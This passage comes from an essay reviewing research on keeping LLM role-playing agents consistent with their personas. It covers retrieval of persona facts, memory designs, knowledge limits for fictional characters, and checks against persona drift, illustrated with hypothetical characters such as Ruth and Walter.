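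Penalising evasion is a problem because some characters are evasive. Ruth, for example, might well refuse to tell a stranger where she banks. Kim and colleagues told both the agents and the people to answer sincerely, which makes the comparison fairer but also makes PICON favour talkative personas.

Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter also failed most of the retest, although their earlier answers were still in the context. Drift doesn't seem to be the main reason, because Consistent LLM's answers about itself were unstable even without a long conversation. When asked the opening questions in a fresh session, it gave matching answers only 31% of the time.

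### Which of the systems retrieve

Developers fine-tuned both of these low scorers, training them further to play personas. (OpenCharacter is a different system from Maiya and colleagues' Open Character Training.) Kim and colleagues observe that the three highest-scoring groups all supply the persona when the model runs, by "prompting or RAG", and that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce robust consistency. Two flaws in this comparison weaken the support it seems to give identity retrieval.

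First, the comparison varies the model as well as the method. The five systems based on prompting or RAG all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model. Consistent LLM comes from Abdulhai and colleagues' work with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that may do poorly on fifty probing questions with or without fine-tuning. A fair test would interview the same Llama model before and after training, with the same personas in its prompt.

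The other is that Kim and colleagues don't say which of the five systems retrieve anything. Nemotron Personas, DeepPersona, Descriptive Personas and Twin 2K 500 are mainly sources of written personas or of data about people, which a developer could put straight into a prompt. Human Simulacra is the most likely to do something more elaborate, since interviewing one of its personas took 187 minutes on average and no other system took more than an hour. If it does retrieve and Nemotron Personas doesn't, retrieval brought no measured gain in internal consistency, where the scores were 0.79 and 0.81. But with ten personas in each group and standard deviations above 0.1, that difference is too small to show which system was more consistent.

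An additional test gives a stronger argument for a detailed identity store. The researchers interviewed one persona from each system, keeping each interview to a single subject, such as the persona's job. The Character.ai persona kept answering, but its internal consistency fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60, apparently because it made up details and later contradicted them. The Nemotron persona, which has a broader profile, stayed between 0.88 and 0.96. An agent with more facts to draw on may need to invent less, though one persona per system is weak evidence.

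All of this concerns what agents say about themselves. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out speaking style, preferences, values and personality, arguing that real people are inconsistent in these too. Ruth could therefore get an excellent score even if she sounded like a committee member throughout.

### Measuring what an agent does

A convincing test would watch how an agent behaves when nobody is asking about its persona. Many measures don't. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask an agent questions about its persona before a conversation, ask them again later, and compare the embeddings of the two answers:

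drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

If Ruth says "I'm against the bypass" both times, her measured drift is 0, whatever she agreed to in between. It would be better to have the engineer offer her the chair of the working group at the fifth exchange and again at the fortieth, each time in a temporary copy of the conversation, as in *ContextEcho*. This also answers the objection that there are fewer chances to show a trait late in a conversation, because both versions of Ruth face the same choice. Unlike a question about her opinions, the offer doesn't remind her of who she is.

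The scorer then has to judge Ruth's choice and ignore wording borrowed from the retrieved facts. Overall impressions are risky for a character like Ruth, because a judge might mark her up for being polite. *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that holistic ratings conflate accurate simulation with socially desirable behaviour. It instead used checklists for specific psychological patterns, and scores from these correlated with human judgements at 0.90. Ruth's checklist could cover whether she accepted the chair, let the engineer into the field or thanked him. Researchers could also test the scorer beforehand with a reply in which Ruth recites every retrieved fact about her distrust of consultants and then accepts the chair. A high score would mean the scorer is rewarding repetition.

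Finally, the test needs agents that are given the same persona text without having to search for it. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) offers a model for this kind of comparison. It uses two life histories that fit one short profile, that of Mara, a 30-year-old software engineer from Montana. In one history she lived in Kyoto for three years, and in the other she has never been to Asia. The test question is where she found the best matcha when she lived in Japan.

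An agent that sees only the profile can't tell which Mara it is, so it answers the same way for both. If m life histories fit the profile and no answer is right for more than one of them, the agent's average score can't exceed 1/m, or one half for two Maras. The benchmark by He and Yu uses nine versions of the agent to separate the effects of a profile, a full life history, retrieval from that history and several further controls. In a pilot with only two pairs of histories, agents with just a profile never told the lives apart, while agents with access to the history did so 87.5% to 100% of the time.

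That shows an agent needs the facts, but remembering Kyoto is still recall rather than conduct. To test conduct, the engineer could make his offer to two versions of Ruth. One version would retrieve her facts, and the other would have the same facts in every prompt, with no search. The election study lacked this second version as a control, among others.

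## How much of an identity to retrieve, and whether it may change

A designer who stores a persona outside the conversation still has to decide how much of the persona to put into each prompt and whether the conversation may change the stored version.

### Traits that no question calls for

Suppose an agent plays Walter, a clerk at a country railway station. His persona has 60 facts, and the software retrieves the five that best match each question. A passenger asks whether the 17:42 will get her to the airport by seven. The search returns Walter's 30 years on the line, his pride in its punctuality, and three other facts about trains. It leaves out "Walter tells people the truth even when they won't like it", because that has nothing to do with timetables. The 17:42 often runs late, but the agent has just read about Walter's pride in the line and tells her she'll be fine.

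Retrieving ten facts about the persona would help only if honesty ranked in the top ten. Otherwise the designer would have to include honesty in every prompt.

Giving the agent all 60 facts may also lead it to mention irrelevant ones. For example, if one fact is that Walter's brother died last winter, an agent that reads it before every reply may bring it up with people buying tickets.

### Two museum exhibits

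Pal and Traum (2025), in *Beyond Simple Personas*, measured what each choice costs. They used characters that museum visitors had once talked to: Sergeant Blackwell, a sarcastic virtual soldier, and Ada and Grace, twin guides at the Boston Museum of Science. Each exhibit came with a large set of visitors' questions and written answers. Pal and Traum compared four ways of answering new questions, the first three using GPT-4o:

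- Summary: a model condenses all the written answers into a description, which goes into every prompt.
- Graph: a model turns the answers into triplets, and all the triplets go into every prompt.
- Retrieval: the software finds the three most similar old questions and supplies them with their answers.
- Prewritten: an older program picks one of the character's written answers and repeats it.

Gemini rated each reply's relevance and style. Another model checked whether the character's written lines supported what the reply claimed.

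| Character and method | Prompt (tokens) | Seconds to first words | Relevance (0–5) | Style (1–5) | Factual support (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, graph | 2,182 | 3.75 | 4.53 | 3.65 | 0.73 |
| Blackwell, summary | 2,080 | 3.45 | 4.46 | 3.85 | 0.54 |
| Blackwell, retrieval | 110 | 0.38 | 4.35 | 3.94 | 0.36 |
| Blackwell, prewritten | – | 0.01 | 3.46 | 4.18 | – |
| Twins, graph | 4,478 | 7.85 | 4.67 | 3.85 | 0.87 |
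| Twins, summary | 4,434 | 7.34 | 4.53 | 3.98 | 0.81 |
| Twins, retrieval | 131 | 0.50 | 4.41 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
| Twins, prewritten | – | 0.01 | 3.29 | 4.04 | – |

Retrieval shortened the prompt by about 95% for Blackwell and 97% for the twins, and was fast enough for spoken conversation. It also kept more of the characters' style than the other two GPT-4o methods, but it made up more details. When a visitor asked whether Blackwell liked Thanksgiving, the retrieval version praised the food, though nothing in his written lines supports this. The graph version told the visitor to ask "the PAO" (the public affairs officer).

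The graph lost other details too. When asked which twin is older, the retrieval version found a written joke about Grace's program finishing twenty minutes before Ada's, while the graph version replied that it didn't have that information.

These differences aren't all due to how much text the model read. The retrieval agents read the characters' own lines, while the other two read a digest, which probably explains much of the difference in style. Nobody tested a prompt containing all the original lines. The form of the text also mattered, since Blackwell's graph and summary were about the same length but differed by 0.20 in factual support, slightly more than the 0.17 between the summary and retrieval. Retrieval also produced the longest replies and the graph the shortest, and a longer reply has more room for unsupported claims. Every test was a single question, so the study provides no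 evidence about drift.

Pal and Traum's good result with the graph doesn't carry over to ID-RAG, because their software never searched the graph. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) tested LightRAG, a method that searches a graph, on 15 characters. LightRAG did worst of the retrieval methods compared, often because it confused people and things or returned uninformative text. In the election study, too, Alice's behavior fit her persona best when she had the whole graph.

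### A fixed core and a searchable past

Some newer designs put a core description into every prompt and search the agent's memory for the rest. Work on remembering users provides some support for this. In *EverMemOS* (2026), adding a consolidated profile of the user to the retrieved episodes raised accuracy from 43.9% to 53.3%.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, built MindMem, a three-layer memory for characters who talk to the same people for weeks. The first layer is the character's description, which is always in the prompt. The second contains notes about the character, the user and their relationship, sorted into 40 categories such as goals and trust. After every ten new memories, a language model revises these notes and links them to the conversations they came from. The third layer contains the conversations.

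At each turn, a small model called Mind reads the description, all the notes, and the 20 past episodes most similar to the user's message. It writes an interpretation of what the user needs and picks the relevant notes and episodes. The software then fetches the conversations linked to those notes. If a user writes "I feel low today", a similarity search might return her old remark that she likes to be alone when upset. Mind can instead pick a note about her upcoming job interview, even though the linked conversations share few words with her message. The same method could help with Walter's honesty, because if it were in the notes, Mind would read it at every turn, whatever the passenger asked.

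The test used 4,617 turns of synthetic dialogue, modelled on a month of real conversations and spread over as many as 43 sessions. It had 511 direct questions about the past and 310 situations in which a good reply would draw on the past unprompted. One comparison skipped the search and gave the model exactly the memories it needed.

| Memory | Used the past unprompted | Answered direct questions |
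|---|---|---|
| A-Mem, the best rival system | 34.8% | 73.4% |
| The correct memories, supplied directly | 50.7% | 96.7% |
| MindMem | 59.0% | 82.6% |

With the correct memories in its prompt, the model answered nearly every direct question but used the memories in only half of the situations. MindMem did better in those situations, probably because it also supplied Mind's interpretation. Even so, in 64 of the 100 MindMem failures that Jia and colleagues examined, the model had received the needed memory.

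*From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores both an event and what it means to the character. If a user mentions gaming late at night, an agent playing a psychologist also records "behavioral fatigue", with a link to the original remark. The persona's profile is always in the prompt, and the system adds the ten memories that best match the question. With histories of 32,000 tokens, the system retrieved 73% of the interpretations it needed, compared with 41% for the best rival. For plain facts, the two best scores were close, at 77% and 74%. But the rivals were not designed to write interpretations, and the researchers had trained their own model on the same kind of data.

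Neither comparison includes an agent that reads its whole history, so they don't show whether searching the past works better than supplying all of it. They also don't test searching the persona, because both designs supply the character's description in full.

### What a character could know

Supplying everything causes a different problem when the source is a novel. Inspector Lestrade shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made when Lestrade wasn't there, even if the deduction is correct. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying in Character*, built ReverieMem to prevent this. It stores each fact f with a set V(f) of the characters who could know it. A character gets into the set by taking part in the event, witnessing it or belonging to an organisation that shares the fact, or because everyone in the story knows it. For a character c, the software searches only the facts

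F_c = {f : c is in V(f)}

ReverieMem also retrieves the character's own memories of scenes and picks a pattern of behaviour to imitate, such as "Lestrade in cautious deference to Holmes". It picks the pattern based on the character's emotional state and keeps it until another emotional event occurs, so the prompt includes some guidance on manner even if the question has nothing to do with manner.

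Tang and colleagues wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them, and on the other 1,944 it should decline to answer. The overall score is low if an agent does badly on either kind:

score = 4,386 / (2,442/a + 1,944/d)

Here a is the share of answerable questions a system got right, and d is the share of unanswerable questions it declined. Ordinary RAG had a = 0.638 and d = 0.100, which gives 0.189.

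| Method | Answered correctly | Declined correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld, the best rival | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without the knowledge limits | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |

Searching the whole book scored worse overall than not searching, because the agent would answer from passages its character had never witnessed. Limiting the search also helped on questions the character could answer, perhaps because it removed distracting facts.

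The test favours ReverieMem in one respect, because the same judgements about who could know each fact determine both what the software may retrieve and which answers count as correct. If someone wrongly decided that Lestrade had heard about a deduction, the agent could repeat the mistake and be marked correct. Tang and colleagues also didn't test a prompt containing everything the character could know. Each question stands alone, so this study doesn't measure drift either.

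Similar limits matter when one character talks to many people. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) keeps the character's memory of its own life separate from its memory of each user. If the software merged these memories, something one user said in private could become part of the persona that other users meet.

### Whether the store should change

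If conversations cannot change the store, the engineer can argue with Ruth for forty exchanges and the next search will still find her opposition to the bypass. An inspector who reads the store today also knows what it will contain next month. Masłowski and Chudziak marked their philosophers' core beliefs as immutable, and Platnick and colleagues never built the update step they proposed, so neither team tested an identity that changes through conversation.

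But a fixed persona can become wrong. If the county moves the bypass off Ruth's land, an agent that still objects to losing the lower field is relying on an outdated fact. This matters even more for an agent that stands in for a real person, who will change jobs and opinions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, lists staleness and contradiction among the ways stored facts fail, and finds that these problems grow with time. To address them, *PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) links each entry in a persona to the events that support or revise it, although its personas describe users rather than the agent.

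Correcting the store doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the correction. In one test in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all the evidence it needed for 306 questions and still got 36 wrong. In 16 of those errors, it had lost track of the current state of something that had changed. An agent whose prompt contains both of Ruth's opinions of the bypass could make the same mistake.

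### Changing mood, fixed identity

A character can also change in the short term without becoming someone else. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, propose a standard they call Dynamic Persona Coherence, which keeps identity fixed but lets emotion respond to events. Traits never change. Three other values run from 0 to 10: current mood, sense of purpose and capacity to cope with stress. After each event, GPT-4o estimates how much each value should move, taking the character's traits into account. For mood S, the rule is

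S_new = S_old + ΔS, kept between 0 and 10

A promotion might raise mood by 2 and sense of purpose by 1.5, but lower the capacity for stress by 0.5. GPT-4o then scores each reply:

coherence = min(traits, (mood + meaning) / 2)

The traits score measures how well the reply fits the character's traits, the mood score measures how well it fits the current mood, and the meaning score measures how well it fits the character's purpose and stress. Because the formula takes the minimum, a reply that suits the mood perfectly but contradicts the traits scores 0. The software rewrites any reply that scores below 0.6, using good earlier replies as examples.

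The researchers tested five personas on three models, in runs of about 100 to 150 turns. The runs began with successes and moved on to setbacks such as public criticism. The baseline was an ordinary persona prompt with the mood fixed at neutral.

| Average score | Ordinary persona | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mood | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Meaning | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.73 | 0.92 |

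Without the rewriting, the system still scored 0.89, so tracking the character's state accounts for most of the gain. But the prompt for the baseline described a neutral mood throughout, so the baseline was almost certain to score poorly on mood.

The trait scores matter more here. Ordinary personas kept their traits almost intact, which Leins and colleagues' students were far less able to do. But these personas faced emotional events rather than someone trying to change their minds, so the result doesn't show that Ruth would resist the engineer. It also isn't a comparison between retrieving some traits and supplying all of them, because both versions include every trait and the full system searches only for examples of good replies.

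Separating mood from identity would be useful for Ruth. After a pleasant afternoon with the engineer, she could be a little warmer to him but would oppose the road as much as before.

### How drift becomes identity

Automatic updates remove that protection if they can change identity as well as mood. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system of digital twins in which a model rewrites part of the persona every ten turns. It reads the current version, the recent dialogue and a set of limits on the character's traits, then adds newly expressed beliefs and commitments. This is meant to prevent drift, but it could also make drift permanent. Suppose Ruth's software did the same without effective limits:

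1. In the first ten turns, Ruth argues against the bypass but politely says that the engineer's drawings are clear. The software changes "Ruth opposes the bypass and distrusts consultants" to "Ruth opposes the bypass but respects the engineer's work."
2. After retrieving that sentence, the agent agrees to look at a route along the edge of her field. The software now writes, "Ruth opposes the current route but is open to alternatives."
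3. The engineer asks her to chair the working group. The agent retrieves its openness to alternatives and accepts. The software writes, "Ruth chairs the working group and wants a route that suits everyone."

Each update fairly summarises what the agent had just done, but nobody gave Ruth a good reason to change her mind. From then on, even a perfect search returns the wrong description of her, and a test that compares her behaviour with the current store would find no drift.

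*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of gradual loss in agents that repeatedly summarise their memories, and measures it by comparing the embedding of the current memory with that of a trusted original. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss the loss. Suppose each of Ruth's three updates turns the embedding by 18 degrees in the same direction. Each new version then has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the one before it, so all three would pass a check that requires 0.9. But the last version is 54 degrees from the original, with a similarity of only 0.59.

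### Checking a revision before saving it

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough set of checks. The system stores a character's lasting beliefs separately from its current state. A change to the beliefs begins as a proposal that cites the events behind it. The software looks for evidence against the proposal and checks whether the situation or a particular relationship could explain the behaviour instead. Several summaries of one event count as a single piece of evidence. Behaviour that the system recommended needs independent support, which should make it harder for an agent to confirm its own drift.

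If the evidence is good enough, the software makes two copies of the character, one with the old beliefs and one with the new, and puts them through the same situations. The new beliefs should affect behaviour only where they apply. The software saves an approved revision as a new version and keeps the old one.

Fu and colleagues ran the system on all 141 episodes of the television comedy *Young Sheldon*. They built the persona from the first season and reviewed it at the end of each of the other six. Over 48 scenes, an LLM judge gave the evolving character 4.48 out of 5 and a character with the first season's persona 4.45. In situations written to test the revisions, however, a score for carrying out the intended change rose by 0.23 on average, and from 0.43 to 0.96 after the third season.

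In the third season's revision, Sheldon may stop arguing and accept the situation for a while when his family steps in. That is development in a boy who is growing up, but the same revision to Ruth would be close to the drift a designer wants to prevent. Counting episodes can't distinguish development from drift, because in both cases there are real examples of the character giving in, so someone has to decide in advance which beliefs experience may change.

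The system approved a revision at all six reviews, so this run never showed it rejecting a bad one at that stage. The evidence came from scripts that professional writers had kept in character, so the run also didn't test how the checks would handle forty exchanges in which an agent had slowly given way to an engineer. The same model played the character, reviewed the changes and judged the results.

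The same study suggests that errors can also enter through false claims about the past. Fu and colleagues asked the agent about events that had never happened, and it scored 0.63 for rejecting them, though there were only two such questions. An engineer who wrongly says "as you agreed last week" is making the same kind of claim, and an agent that goes along with it may save the agreement as a memory.

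### Other safeguards

Some systems limit what goes into the store. Qi and colleagues save a reply as an example only if it scores at least 0.85 for coherence. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to write no interpretation when there is little evidence. Both rules are sensible, but neither team reports how much its rule reduces errors in the store.

*BRIDGE* lets passing details change quickly but core personality only very slowly. It also checks before each reply that the character's behaviour, intentions and memories agree. The whole system cut severe contradictions by more than half. Slow change would keep one friendly afternoon from altering Ruth's personality, but it would also make her slow to accept that the road had moved.

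If a bad entry gets through, deleting it may not be enough. In a case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had stored the wrong name for a button in three places: its raw record of a web page, a note based on that record, and a short saved answer. Several repair methods deleted all three entries, but the agent still failed to give the right name. A method that replaced the entries with corrected versions and reran the affected steps recovered the right name. This is only one case, but Ruth's software would face the same problem. Restoring "Ruth opposes the bypass" would leave in place the transcript in which she accepted the chair, along with any plans she had made for the working group's first meeting.
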